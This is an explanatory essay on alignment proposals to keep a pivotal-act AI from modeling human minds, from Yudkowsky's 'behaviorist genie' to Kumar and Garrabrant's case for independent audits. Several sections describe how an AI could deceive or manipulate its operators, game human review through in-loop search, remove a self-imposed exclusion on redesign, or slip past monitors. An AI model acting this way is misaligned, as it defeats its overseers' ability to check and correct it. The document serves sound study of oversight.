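# Keeping the first pivotal-act AI from modeling human minds

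## Pivotal acts, task AI and what it means to model people

AI alignment is the study of how to make advanced AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Some researchers have proposed that the first AI anyone uses to change the world's course should know physics and engineering very well but almost nothing about human psychology. They reason that such an AI would be poor at deceiving or manipulating the people who run it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described one version of this idea in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which he wrote much of the material on alignment. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes a related case. Other researchers think that the restriction would severely limit what the AI could do, or that an AI needs knowledge of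 human psychology to be safe.

### The pivotal act

A pivotal act is an action that changes the world's situation enough to remove or greatly reduce the danger from later, unsafe AI. The worry behind the term is that dangerous AI will spread. If many groups become able to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, one group's care does not protect anyone from another group's carelessness. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* concludes that a group with good reason to build an AGI at all in that situation should use it to stop other AGIs from destroying the world.

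Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires such an act to make a large positive difference a billion years from now. Its candidates include raising human intelligence well beyond that of the smartest people alive, copying human minds into computers and running them at high speed ("uploading"), and preventing the rise of any hostile superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability. The usual example of prevention is an AI that melts all the world's GPUs, the chips AI runs on. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (one of the best-known conjectures in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not count. Each would be welcome, but none would stop laboratories from building dangerous AI.

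Arbital explains the difference with a deck of cards. Someone keeps dealing until an ace turns up. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that ends in disaster. An act that shifts the aces left in the deck from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal. An act that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, because the game goes on much as before. The definition is strict because a determined grant-seeker can tie almost anything to the fate of the world, for instance by arguing that unemployed truckers slow the economy, which sours relations between countries, which makes an AI arms race harder to prevent.

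A pivotal act need not finish the job. In one of Arbital's examples an AI builds the equipment to scan the brains of fifty researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. The fifty would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. But at that speed one calendar day gives them about 27 years of work, and the race they were losing has become a different one. (Readers of older texts should know that until late 2021 Arbital also used "pivotal" for catastrophes of the same size. The word now covers only the good events.)

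Some people accept the goal but dislike the idea of one laboratory acting for everybody. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for reaching the same kind of outcome through a process spread over many actors, which it says would create safer relations between laboratories and militaries.

People who want an AI to perform a pivotal act also want the weakest AI that could do it. According to Arbital's *Minimality principle*, every bit of extra power in the first AGI adds danger, so its builders should pick the least dangerous plan that keeps the next AGIs from destroying the world six months later. On this view, a plan's danger depends mainly on the kind of thinking it requires of the AI, and only secondarily on how risky its physical steps look. A plan that uses alarming machinery but needs only narrow engineering thought can be safer than a gentle-looking plan that requires the AI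 to search every field of knowledge for ways to reach its goal. Builders should make such broad searches rare and visible, and require the programmers' permission for each. Thinking about people is another kind of thought that designers might try to keep out of the AI.

It is easy to make a system perfectly safe if it doesn't have to be useful. Arbital's example is a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. Arbital also considers a tightly confined AI that can output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems chosen in advance, but notes that there is no obvious way to save the world with one. It is harder to find something between the rock and an unrestricted superintelligence. In a passage that *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes with approval, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody in his community had named an act weak enough to be passively safe but strong enough to stop every other AGI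 from destroying the world a year later. Building an AI that excels at engineering but knows little about minds is an attempt to come close to this by starting with a powerful system and removing one large source of danger. The AI would still be dangerous in many other ways.

### Task AI and its operators

Proponents have in mind a task AI for this work, one that carries out limited jobs and has no open-ended goals of its own. Its operators give it those jobs, check its work and can stop it. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terms, calling a task AI a "genie" and an AI that pursues long-term goals in the world on its own authority a "sovereign". "Paint this car pink" is a task if the AI treats it as done once the car is pink. If the AI would go on to add more coats and then put a guard on the garage, to make it slightly more certain that the car is pink, the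 designers have failed to build a task AI.

Arbital gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A genie can ask its operators what they meant, before and during the job. Its designers can limit its abilities to what the job requires. They also have less to specify, since "Cure cancer, without killing the patients or causing other harm" is hard to convey to a machine, but probably less hard than everything that humans value. Arbital still describes the step from sovereign to genie as one from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie also creates a problem unrelated to engineering, because its operators face a standing temptation to misuse it.

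Much of this safety depends on the operators' judgment. They answer the questions, read the plans and decide whether to press the stop button. If the AI knows enough about people to predict what will reassure the operators, it has a way to get a bad plan approved, and the checks become much less useful.

### What counts as modeling people

A human model is any representation inside an AI that lets it predict what people think, want, approve or do, whether designers built it on purpose or the AI picked it up in training. *Thoughts on Human Models* gives the example of a program that predicts very accurately whether people would answer yes or no to a described outcome. The term covers a good deal of ground, though, and much of the later disagreement turns on which part of the ground someone has in view. Kumar and Garrabrant discuss an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city, and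 that job can serve to lay out the kinds of human model as a ladder:

1. People as physical bodies. Passengers have weight and width, and they fall over if the train brakes too hard.
2. Statistics of behavior. Some thousands of people enter the central station between eight and nine on a weekday, fewer when it rains. A table like this can be accurate without a word about what anybody thinks.
3. The beliefs and wants of a typical person. A passenger avoids an empty platform at night because she believes it is dangerous, even if the crime figures show that it is not.
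4. The particular operators. The engineer who approves the design reads the summary closely, skims the appendix on costs and distrusts long tunnels.
5. Institutions such as governments and markets. The city council may drop the plan before an election, and lenders may then ask for a higher rate.

Between the ridership table and the nervous passenger, the AI acquires what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what another agent believes and wants, including beliefs that are false. Suppose a technician sees on a gauge that a tank is full and leaves the room, and a colleague drains the tank while she is away. An AI with theory of mind predicts that she will act as if the tank were still full, while an AI that tracks only the tank wrongly predicts that she will act on its true level.

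The order of the ladder is rough. Institutions are at the top because a good forecast of a government usually has to account for what officials believe and what they expect of one another, but an analyst can forecast some markets tolerably from past prices alone, which are only statistics of behavior. Modeling people is also a matter of degree, and the degree depends heavily on the job. An AI that writes advertisements needs to know much more about people than one that works on fluid dynamics. Any useful job probably requires at least some modeling of people. As *Thoughts on Human Models* points out, even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever composed it, and a transit system is built for people to use.

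Arbital therefore draws the line by how detailed the models are. The AI may represent minds only with models from a class that its designers have approved beforehand. On the ladder, this permits models of bodies and very likely ridership tables, but not any rich account of what a typical person believes and wants. Arbital allows a possible exception for the operators. The AI could have a somewhat better model of what the programmers intend, as long as the model isn't good enough to let it manipulate them. Arbital has no separate rule for institutions, but forecasting what a government will do from more than its past votes and budgets would require the kind of model the designers had excluded.

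The exception for operators is delicate because an AI needs some idea of what an instruction's author would object to in order to follow it well, and that idea is already a small model of the author. A critic in the discussion below Arbital's entry on task AI doubts that a machine could carry out instructions at all without predicting its user well. Yudkowsky's side replies that a cautious AI could avoid side effects in general and report the large ones it expects, which might require far less knowledge of the person reading the report.

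### Deception and manipulation

The proposal aims to prevent two dangers that people often confuse, deception and manipulation. An AI deceives someone when it causes them to hold a false belief because this serves its objective. For example, it might tell its operators that a reactor part passed a stress test it had failed, so that they will approve the design. Manipulation is steering someone's decisions by exploiting how they think, and it doesn't require saying anything false. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who wants to keep a friend off a plane and tells the friend about real recent crashes.

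Both definitions seem to imply that a machine has purposes. Carroll and colleagues treat a system as having intent when observers can understand its behavior as reasoning or planning toward some objective, which makes no claim about an inner life. They say researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in this sense. They distinguish manipulation from open persuasion by its covertness, the degree to which a person is unaware of the attempt to influence them.

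Carroll and colleagues class deception as a special case of manipulation. For an AI that knows engineering but not people, it is more useful to separate the two, because they require different knowledge. The true stories about plane crashes work only on someone who overweights vivid events, and a manipulator has to know that, or at least have learned that such stories work. A forged stress test works on anyone who trusts the instrument, and the forger needs to know what a passing result looks like, which is a fact about reactor parts.

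### Why the question is hard now

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant suggested steering research so that advanced AI would not develop human models by default. They wrote that an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual world seems much less likely to develop them than one that learns from human text and video. The leading companies went on to train their systems on text and video.

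OpenAI's public summary of the training content for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, lists more than a million hours of publicly available audiovisual material, partly as transcripts and captions, and gives August 6, 2026 as the latest collection date. For the earlier GPT-5.5, OpenAI names text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anthropic (2026) describes web crawling for its model Claude Opus 5 that ran from March 2024 to July 2026 and could take in most forms of publicly available online data. These companies describe filtering their data for such things as quality, safety, duplicates and personal information, but a novel about a jealous husband would presumably pass all of these filters. Training after this first stage adds more information about what people approve of. Anthropic reports, for example, that it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 substantial further training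 to make it an effective assistant with the values the company has written down for it.

It is harder to establish how much human psychology a model absorbs from all this than to establish what it was trained on. Carroll and colleagues observed in 2023 that novels and other training texts contain manipulation, that language models can learn to imitate it, and that filtering it out is difficult because it is often subtle. They also cited evidence that language models infer the hidden states of the people who wrote their training texts, but called that interpretation contested. A more recent sign is the section on metagaming in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Metagaming is the company's term for a model considering, in its written-out reasoning, how it will be graded or rewarded. This does not prove that the AI models its operators, because the grader may be a program, but it does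 show that developers now have to watch for reasoning about whoever or whatever does the checking.

A designer who starts with the methods of 2026 therefore gets an AI with extensive models of people, even without trying to. To build the AI that the proposal describes, the designer would have to keep most of the human record out of training, or train on it and then remove the knowledge of people.

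Proponents argue that an AI with little grasp of minds would leave its operators' judgment intact, so they could find its faults in time to correct them. Opponents argue that such an AI would be weaker and harder to build than its rivals, and that an AI has to understand people to do what they mean. They disagree about whether anyone can train such an AI, whether developers can remove knowledge of people from a model and verify that it is gone, whether ignorance of psychology prevents deception, and whether a world-altering act can succeed when the AI behind it cannot predict how people and institutions will react.

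## Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that understands matter but not minds

Yudkowsky took the name "behaviorist genie" from psychology. Arbital compares such an AI to a follower of B. F. Skinner in a period when scientists lost prestige by discussing what went on inside a person's mind. Skinner, an American psychologist, explained behavior by surroundings and rewards. A Skinnerian can predict that a pigeon will keep pecking a disk that has brought it grain, without any theory of what the pigeon believes. A behaviorist genie would predict people, and possibly itself, in roughly this way. Its understanding of materials and machines would have no such limit.

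Yudkowsky thinks this may be one of the few restrictions that make an AI safer to build without making it useless for changing the world's situation. The AI could perform only some kinds of pivotal act. It would be well suited to melting the world's GPUs, which looks like a problem in chemistry and robotics. Raising human intelligence would probably suit it badly, because that seems to require the knowledge of thinking that the designers left out.

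### Five aims

Arbital gives five aims for the design:

- (a) The AI should not commit mindcrime when it models humans. Mindcrime is harm to conscious beings that exist only inside an AI's computations.
- (b) The AI should not model distant superintelligences or alien civilizations.
- (c) The AI should not manipulate its programmers.
- (d) The AI's internal processes should not commit mindcrime.
- (e) The AI should have a somewhat harder time improving itself.

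Only aim (c) concerns the operators. Aims (a) and (b) concern other minds, human and alien, and (d) and (e) concern the AI's own workings. The dispute over human models has since largely been about whether an AI could mislead the people who run it, so readers who know that dispute may be surprised by how much of the Arbital page deals with aliens and suffering software.

Modeling aliens is a concern because an AI might take seriously the possibility that it is running inside a simulation. If it worked out in detail what the simulation's owners wanted, it might start acting to please them, and its real operators would lose control to beings who may not exist. The reasoning behind aim (e) is that designing a better AI requires understanding how minds work, so an AI with a poor grasp of minds, including its own, should be worse at it.

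### Mindcrime and the nonperson predicate

Arbital's *Mindcrime* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the term mindcrime for cases in which an AI does moral harm merely by thinking. The worry arises because better predictions usually require more detailed models. A rough model of an airplane includes its shape, mass and engine power. A model good enough for engineers also includes the airflow over the wings, which makes it much like a simulated flight. *Mindcrime* applies the same reasoning to a man called Fred. A model that predicts Fred very accurately may contain something so close to human thought that it is conscious, even though it is not Fred. If the AI tries out a million hypotheses about an unhappy Fred and deletes each one that predicts badly, it may have created a million unhappy people and killed them.

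The number of simulated people could exceed the human population, since an AI might run many versions of each person. An AI might also model minds when its task has nothing to do with psychology, since even reading the directions on a toaster oven requires working out what their writer was trying to say. Arbital adds that some component of the AI, such as the part that allocates memory, might be conscious, and so might the AI's models of its own future versions.

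A "nonperson predicate" is a test that would tell an AI which computations it may safely run. In his 2008 blog post *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky defined it as a test that returns 1 for every program that is a person and either 0 or 1 for any other program. Only a result of 0 is conclusive, and it proves that the program is not a person. A test that always returns 1 meets the definition, but it would never clear the AI to run anything. A useful test has to return 0 for many complicated programs, including models of people good enough for the AI's task. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no such test.

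Arbital gives several reasons to expect that a test for programs that are not people will be hard to find. Nobody knows which properties make a program conscious, and even a partial list of safe programs would require some solid knowledge of them. The test also can't approve a whole category of programs because it sounds harmless. In a model of gravity, for example, a large enough system of orbiting bodies could in principle act as a computer, and that computer could run a person. An AI under pressure to predict people well might end up in such a loophole, because once the designers block the best way of modeling a person, the next best way is unusually likely to be a person that the test fails to recognize. One commenter on the page added that the test must not itself create a person while it analyzes a program.

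Yudkowsky objects to asking a well-behaved AI to solve the problem, because it may have to simulate people to predict what they would conclude about consciousness. It would then commit the crime while learning to avoid it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in the comments. He thought that even a primitive understanding of its makers' views would let an AI recognize the worst offenses, and that it could ask a human about doubtful cases. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could record a great deal of what he says on the subject and still not know how to apply it to computer programs. They did not resolve the disagreement, which seems to depend on how hard each of them thinks it is for a machine to learn philosophy from examples.

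A behaviorist genie would avoid much of this difficulty by never building detailed models of people. Other options listed on Arbital include finishing the philosophy of consciousness within a couple of decades and tolerating the problem until humanity spreads to the stars. Someone who doubts that software can be conscious will give little weight to (a) and (d). Even a perfect nonperson predicate would not solve (c), since an entirely unconscious model of an operator can still predict which plans she will approve.

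### A genie that may rewrite itself

The more ambitious of Arbital's two designs is a genie that may modify its own code. Whenever it tries to predict something, part of the system checks whether the task is turning into one about a mind. If it is, the system sends the task to a special class of models that the designers have approved. Suppose the genie is designing a bridge and needs to know how fast the deck will wear. The effect of salt on steel is ordinary chemistry, but wear also depends on traffic, which depends on what drivers decide. The check should detect this and supply a table of traffic counts, so the genie never reasons about why drivers prefer one route to another.

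The check has to work every time, and it has to cover things that people have only partly shaped, which on Earth means nearly everything an engineer deals with. The price of copper, the wording of a safety standard and the order in which a laboratory ran its tests all partly reflect what somebody wanted. A check that reacted to every such influence would interrupt the genie constantly, while a laxer one would let it build a model of people from material that seemed to be only about engineering.

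Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, treated this as a case of the more general problem of stopping an AI from modeling one part of reality while it models the rest well. He asked how to build an AI that predicts the world superbly but neither knows nor tries to find out what is in a particular basement. He guessed that simple solutions would lead the AI to construct something that was not technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose. He also asked how to build a superb mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. It would have to avoid adding up the digits, because their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 9. It would also have trouble if someone asked it to multiply 3 by 100 + 10 + 1, because the product is 333.

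Yudkowsky added that a practical exclusion might not have to be perfect. A genie that is bad at predicting its operators may be good enough for (c), but for (a) even one conscious model would be a harm.

Self-modification makes the problem harder because the exclusion must be "reflectively stable", meaning that the AI has no reason to remove it when redesigning itself. But an AI built to predict well has an obvious reason to remove anything that makes its predictions worse. At the end of 2015, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to build a stable exclusion.

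The forum essay *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* describes one way an exclusion might fail. A limited AI notices that it cannot think about distant superintelligences and correctly guesses that its makers put the block there to protect it. But it cannot rule out that hostile aliens installed the block and are posing as its makers. So, out of loyalty to its makers, it removes the block to find out. The essay acknowledges that this is a single scenario with obvious objections. The scenario also concerns aliens, not operators, but it does show that an AI's good intentions would not be enough to keep an exclusion in place.

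### A genie with a fixed algorithm

In Arbital's other design, called KANSI (known-algorithm non-self-improving), the AI does not modify itself. Its builders know its algorithm, monitor everything it uses, and have shaped its abilities so that it is poor at modeling people. Because they chose its models, it starts with only limited ones. The remaining danger is that it builds better models of people somewhere else, for example in a helper program it writes.

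Under Yudkowsky's proposal, human monitors would approve each new subject before the AI could study it. They would allow metallurgy but never the modeling of distant superintelligences or strategies for manipulating programmers. According to Arbital, this might solve most of the problem, provided that nothing ever gets past the list of approved subjects, even by accident. That condition is demanding, because a monitor might well approve dull subjects such as document formatting, approval statistics and meeting schedules one at a time, and together they could give the AI a fair model of the person who approves its plans.

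The monitors may also be too slow. Arbital discusses an AI that tries to open a new area of human modeling once per second, which makes 86,400 requests a day. At one minute each, a reviewer can handle 480 in an eight-hour shift, so the project would need 180 shifts a day for these requests alone. Software could check the requests instead, but then the builders would need the same reliable detector that the self-modifying genie needs.

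Neither design looks much like the AI that companies now build. *The Problem*, a 2025 position statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), stresses that developers grow modern systems and do not design them. A learning algorithm produces the network, and nobody can say why the result makes a given choice. According to the statement, modern methods also offer no way to put a particular inner property into a system or to verify that it is there. The self-modifying genie requires a dependable internal check and the fixed-algorithm AI requires builders who understand its every part, so someone would have to invent a different way of making AI before either design could work. (Whether researchers can instead remove knowledge of people from a network they have already grown is a separate question.)

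### What Yudkowsky concedes

Even if a behaviorist genie worked, its builders would still need most of the theory of task AI and most of a solution to corrigibility, the property that makes an AI accept correction and shutdown. An AI that has no model of human psychology can still do great damage while following a badly worded order.

The restriction also makes instructions harder to word. Yudkowsky calls it very severe because it rules out several obvious ways of teaching an AI what people want, even when the AI only has to carry out commands. Suppose the operators tell the genie to clear a building site. An AI that models people might infer that the operators want to keep the old oak by the gate and the neighbor's fence. The genie has little basis for that inference, so the operators have to list the oak, the fence, and everything else they would object to losing.

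Yudkowsky acknowledges that easier kinds of genie may exist, and that there may be no class of models both rich enough to be useful and limited enough to be safe. In a comment below the entry, Christiano doubted that the restriction was likely to be used or would make the problem much easier.

### The proposal in 2021 and 2022

In March 2021 Yudkowsky summed up the idea in a remark on a draft by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Cotra had written that people would probably want ways to supervise, or justifiably trust, models more capable than nearly all humans in nearly all fields. Yudkowsky replied that she should want an AGI that was superhuman at engineering but below human level at modeling and manipulating people, if that was possible at all.

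Cotra called this a fair point and added a footnote about an AI that is superhuman in certain kinds of engineering but not yet at human level in modeling and manipulating people. She wrote that building such an AI and using it to reduce the danger from other AI projects could be really good, because nobody would first have to work out how to supervise every kind of superhuman model. Her version differs slightly from Arbital's, which describes a limit that designers impose and maintain. Her "not yet" means the AI's weakness with people could be temporary, and its builders would make use of it before the AI improves.

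Yudkowsky's other comments on the draft show why he was unsure that anyone could build a behaviorist genie. He complained that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, plainly contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where that knowledge was or how to make the model use it instead of some other pattern it had stored. The genie's builders would have to distinguish knowledge of engines from knowledge of people inside such a system.

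The proposal came up again in 2022, this time in fiction. Yudkowsky announced in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing a list of principles for an AI that carries out one task without destroying the world. The list was for *Project Lawful*, an online novel he was writing with a co-author. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* explains that people in one of the story's worlds have planned a limited AI for emergencies, with every safeguard they have thought of. They have not built it because they think anyone who builds something so dangerous should expect a disaster.

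*Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, a forum repost of the list, includes an entry called "Behaviorism", whose short version is that the AI "shall not model other minds in predictively-accurate detail." The longer version returns to the hostile aliens. The AI considers that it may be in a box they built, and that they will give it the worst possible score unless its work influences the operators in a certain way. It may also reason that far more copies of it are in alien boxes than in the real world, and conclude that the real world hardly matters. Other principles on the list ought to stop this reasoning too, but an AI that does not model minds at all would never begin it. The entry mentions manipulation of the operators only as something the aliens might demand.

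The entry on "domaining", which is more relevant to the operators, requires the AI to learn only what its task needs and to keep different fields apart in its thinking. The AI should not be reasoning about its operators while it works out how to build a tool for moving molecules. The entry therefore assumes that the AI has some model of its operators, "hopefully" a crude one. Domaining restricts where the AI can use this model, in addition to the limit that behaviorism places on the model's quality.

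Under the list's entry on legibility, the AI would ideally reason in concepts close to its operators' own, so that they could inspect its plans directly. Otherwise the AI has to explain a plan too strange for humans to follow, by choosing whatever words bring the operators' brains into a state that counts as "understanding". The list calls this obviously dangerous, since words can produce a feeling of understanding without being true. A behaviorist genie would be bad at choosing such words, but presumably also bad at honest explanation, so its operators would depend even more on being able to read the plan itself.

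### MIRI's position in 2025 and 2026

Yudkowsky's institute no longer puts its main effort into designs of this kind. MIRI (2025) says that it focused on technical research from 2000 to about 2022 and has since turned to raising the alarm about the race to superintelligence. Nate Soares, its president, had already written in December 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response, according to *The Problem*.

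MIRI now wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to do this, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) outlines it. The United States and China would sign first. They would gather AI chips into monitored facilities and ban every training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had already passed ten times that amount by 2025. The treaty recognizes a right to carry out narrow cyber or military attacks, as a last resort, on facilities developing superintelligence. Scher also wrote a statement on the extinction threat that Soares, Yudkowsky and others endorsed on behalf of MIRI.

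Like a pivotal act, the treaty is meant to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI, but it relies on inspectors and law rather than on an AI. It makes no use of a behaviorist genie. The draft permits narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and some of these might use AI with detailed knowledge of matter and little knowledge of people. But an AI capable of melting the world's GPUs would very likely fall under the ban on superintelligence, even if it had little knowledge of psychology.

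MIRI hopes that a halt would leave time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds, and researchers could then reconsider the behaviorist genie as one candidate. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, argued in a podcast interview for a different design, an AI that has no values of its own, defers entirely to its operators, and does not care whether they shut it down. To defer to its operators, such an AI has to understand what they mean, which probably requires a better model of them than a behaviorist genie could have.

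## Kumar and Garrabrant's case: more independent audits and a clearer line to monitor

Kumar and Garrabrant put the operators first, whereas only one of Yudkowsky's five aims concerns them. Their 2019 essay is mainly about how far people can trust an AI's work when it looks good to them, which they think depends heavily on whether the AI knew what looks good to people. Ramana Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant was a research fellow at MIRI. Garrabrant has said that he ranted at Kumar, who then wrote the essay. Two years later, Garrabrant said the essay had left out his strongest reason, which is about what an overseer can hope to see inside an AI.

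### The transit design and its reviewers

In the essay's main example, a team has built an AGI and wants it to design a mass transit system for a new city. The team isn't sure it has solved the safety problems, but it is confident enough to try. It runs the AI in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, first on data from an invented city and then on data from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, performance figures and other supporting evidence. The team now has to decide whether to give the AI the real city's data and build what it proposes.

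Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AI had produced it without modeling people. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it. One such procedure is approval, which people give with limited information and time. An AI that can predict approval may win it with a good design or with one that merely appeals to the reviewers. Where the two differ, the AI's work will tend toward the appealing one, because the team has no way to measure what people want apart from human judgment.

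This is a case of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. A test score is a fairly good measure of what a student knows if she studies the material, but if she studies past tests instead, it measures how well she passes tests. The higher her score then climbs, the less it reflects her grasp of the material. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want an independent audit, a check by a judge whose weaknesses did not shape the AI's output.

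Some made-up numbers show how much independence can matter. Suppose the AI submits designs for 1,000 invented cities and one design in ten is good. The reviewers pass 90% of the good designs, and the share of bad designs they pass depends on whether the AI has learned what they like.

| | Good designs passed | Bad designs passed | Chance that a passed design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI has not learned what reviewers like (5% of bad designs pass) | 90 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 0.67 |
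| AI has learned what reviewers like (60% of bad designs pass) | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 0.14 |

Before review, a design has a 0.10 chance of being good. Approval raises this to 0.67 if the AI doesn't know the reviewers, but only to 0.14 if it does, in which case the team learns almost nothing from its review.

More reviewers may not help much. One reader of the essay imagined three safety measures that each work 60% of the time, any one of which is enough to prevent an accident. At least one works 94% of the time if they fail independently, but only 60% of the time if they always fail together. An AI that knows what persuades engineers in general would tend to make all the reviewers fail together.

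The table assumes that both AIs produce the same share of good designs. That may be unfair to the AI that models people, because it knows more about what passengers want. If 57% of its designs were good, its approved designs would be as trustworthy as the other AI's, even if 60% of its bad designs passed the audit. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, similarly objected that the audit's independence matters far less than getting the AI right in the first place.

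People also prefer not to be fooled, and an AI that models them well might learn to respect that preference. Kumar and Garrabrant don't want to depend on this, because the team would have to trust that the AI had learned the preference correctly and would act on it. The team ran the audit because it wasn't sure of such things.

### In-loop and outer-loop optimization

A short search can raise the chance that a bad design passes review from 5% to 60%. Say the AI can find no good design for one of the cities, so it sketches 18 bad ones. If each has an independent 5% chance of getting past the reviewers, the chance that at least one of them would is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60%. An AI that can predict the reviewers' verdict exactly will find such a design, if there is one, and submit it. Kumar and Garrabrant call this in-loop optimization, because the AI selects for what reviewers like within its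 own search, before anyone sees the result. A powerful AI might search through millions of candidates.

An AI without a human model can't select designs in this way, but the team can do it by accident. When the reviewers reject a strange design, the team will probably debug the system and try again. This process, called outer-loop optimization, gradually removes the flaws that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, so the project drifts toward systems that fool them, even though nothing in those systems represents a reviewer. With the same made-up numbers, allowing up to three submissions per city lowers the chance that an approved design is good from 0.67 to 0.44, if debugging doesn't improve the designs in any other way.

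Kumar and Garrabrant consider outer-loop pressure weaker and less worrying because it acts only when people review something, while in-loop pressure can act at every step of the AI's search. A team can also count its own rounds of review and grow more suspicious with each one, but it has no count of the designs the AI considered and dropped.

How a team responds to a rejection also matters. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a forum post on tests for AIs that pursue something their makers did not intend, gives the example of finding someone who speaks French. One person asks people to translate a phrase, and the first to manage it does speak French. Bob instead puts up a poster offering £1,000,000 to the first person on the next corner who can say "I want a million pounds" in French. His test fails because the poster lets people prepare, so a passer-by who knows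 no French gets the translation from ChatGPT and collects the money.

Similarly, a team that scraps a rejected system and starts again from an unrelated idea gets a new one-in-ten chance of a good design each time, so the first design to pass is still good with probability 0.67. A team that keeps adjusting one system until it passes is more like Bob. Starting over does not make a weak test reliable, though. In another example from the post, 1% of AIs are aligned and an aligned AI is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

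A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, warns against treating training and testing as separate, since a normal training objective already contains many rough indicators of alignment. How well developers can measure alignment afterward depends on what they leave out of training. That fits the argument for independent audits. If a company trains an assistant on people's judgments of its answers, more judgments of the same kind are a poor way to check the result.

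### Bugs, threats and unexpected agents

Even with a complete theory of safe AI, the builders of the first AGI could make a programming mistake and build something slightly different from what they designed. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system near the intended design to be safe too. They expect an AI's mistakes to depend on what it knows, and think mistakes that draw on knowledge of human preferences are more dangerous.

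Their simplest case is a flipped sign. The team intends a limited task but makes such a serious mistake that the AI pursues some objective without limit. If the objective is solving puzzles, the AI may still kill everyone by taking the resources they need. But if the objective is based on human preferences and a plus has become a minus, the AI has a reason to bring about what people most want to avoid.

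OpenAI had a small accident of this kind later in 2019, while training its language model GPT-2 on people's ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed a penalty for unnatural text, and the output stayed fluent. OpenAI had told the raters to give very low marks to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it had finished.

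Shah was not persuaded that a flipped sign is a danger for AGI. He doesn't expect anyone to build a general-purpose optimizer and give it a formula for human values that nobody can ever correct. The GPT-2 accident partly supports both sides. It shows that the sign of a learned preference can flip in an ordinary neural network, but the researchers could fix the code and train again.

A bug could also produce an AI that manipulates people. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a good psychological model makes it much easier to break into secure systems, hide activity and manipulate operators, because an AI can use it to predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. They add that modeling humans is "very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small design change could turn an AI that does one into an AI that does the other. One reader thought this sounded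 like magical thinking. He described a police analyst who fits a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and asked whether anyone would call that model dangerously close to one that plans the perfect crime.

Another concern is that if an AI accurately represents what its operators value and cares about it, outsiders can threaten those things to make the AI comply. An extortionist might, for example, promise to poison a city's water unless the AI hands over a weapon design. That threat wouldn't work on an AI that knows and cares nothing about the city. Critics replied that anyone with goals faces this problem, whether or not they have bugs, and Shah said he would rather have an aligned AI that people can threaten than an unaligned one that they can't. A task AI might be safe without caring about the city, so it doesn't quite fit Shah's choice, but an extortionist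 could still threaten to wreck its task.

The last risk is that an AI might end up containing unexpected agents, parts that pursue their own goals. People choose actions for their consequences, so an AI looking for the best way to predict them searches a space that includes other systems that choose this way. It might settle on one with goals that nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant think modeling people increases this risk only slightly. They also list mindcrime, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky.

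### Telling thoughts about physics from thoughts about people

In early 2021 Garrabrant explained his view again in a forum discussion and then in a recorded conversation with Shah. By then he had a clearer idea of what he meant by calling human modeling "close" to manipulation. He still thought an AI might go from modeling humans to manipulating them, but his main point was that an overseer watching the AI's internal workings can hardly tell the two apart.

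If an engineer reads the summary of a transit plan closely but skims the appendix on costs, an honest AI that knows this puts its warning about a cost overrun in the summary, where she will see it, while a manipulative AI puts it in the appendix. Both have the same accurate model of her, so detecting that model doesn't show how the AI means to use it. But an AI assigned to design transistors shouldn't have a detailed model of her reading habits, so a monitor that detects one can raise an alarm without judging the AI's intentions.

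Garrabrant was pessimistic about oversight in general. He thought that with about 20 years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI's superhuman thoughts about physics from its thoughts about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models its overseers to manipulate them from one that models them for legitimate reasons. His example of legitimate modeling was iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's proposal to train an AI on the work of people who have AI assistants.

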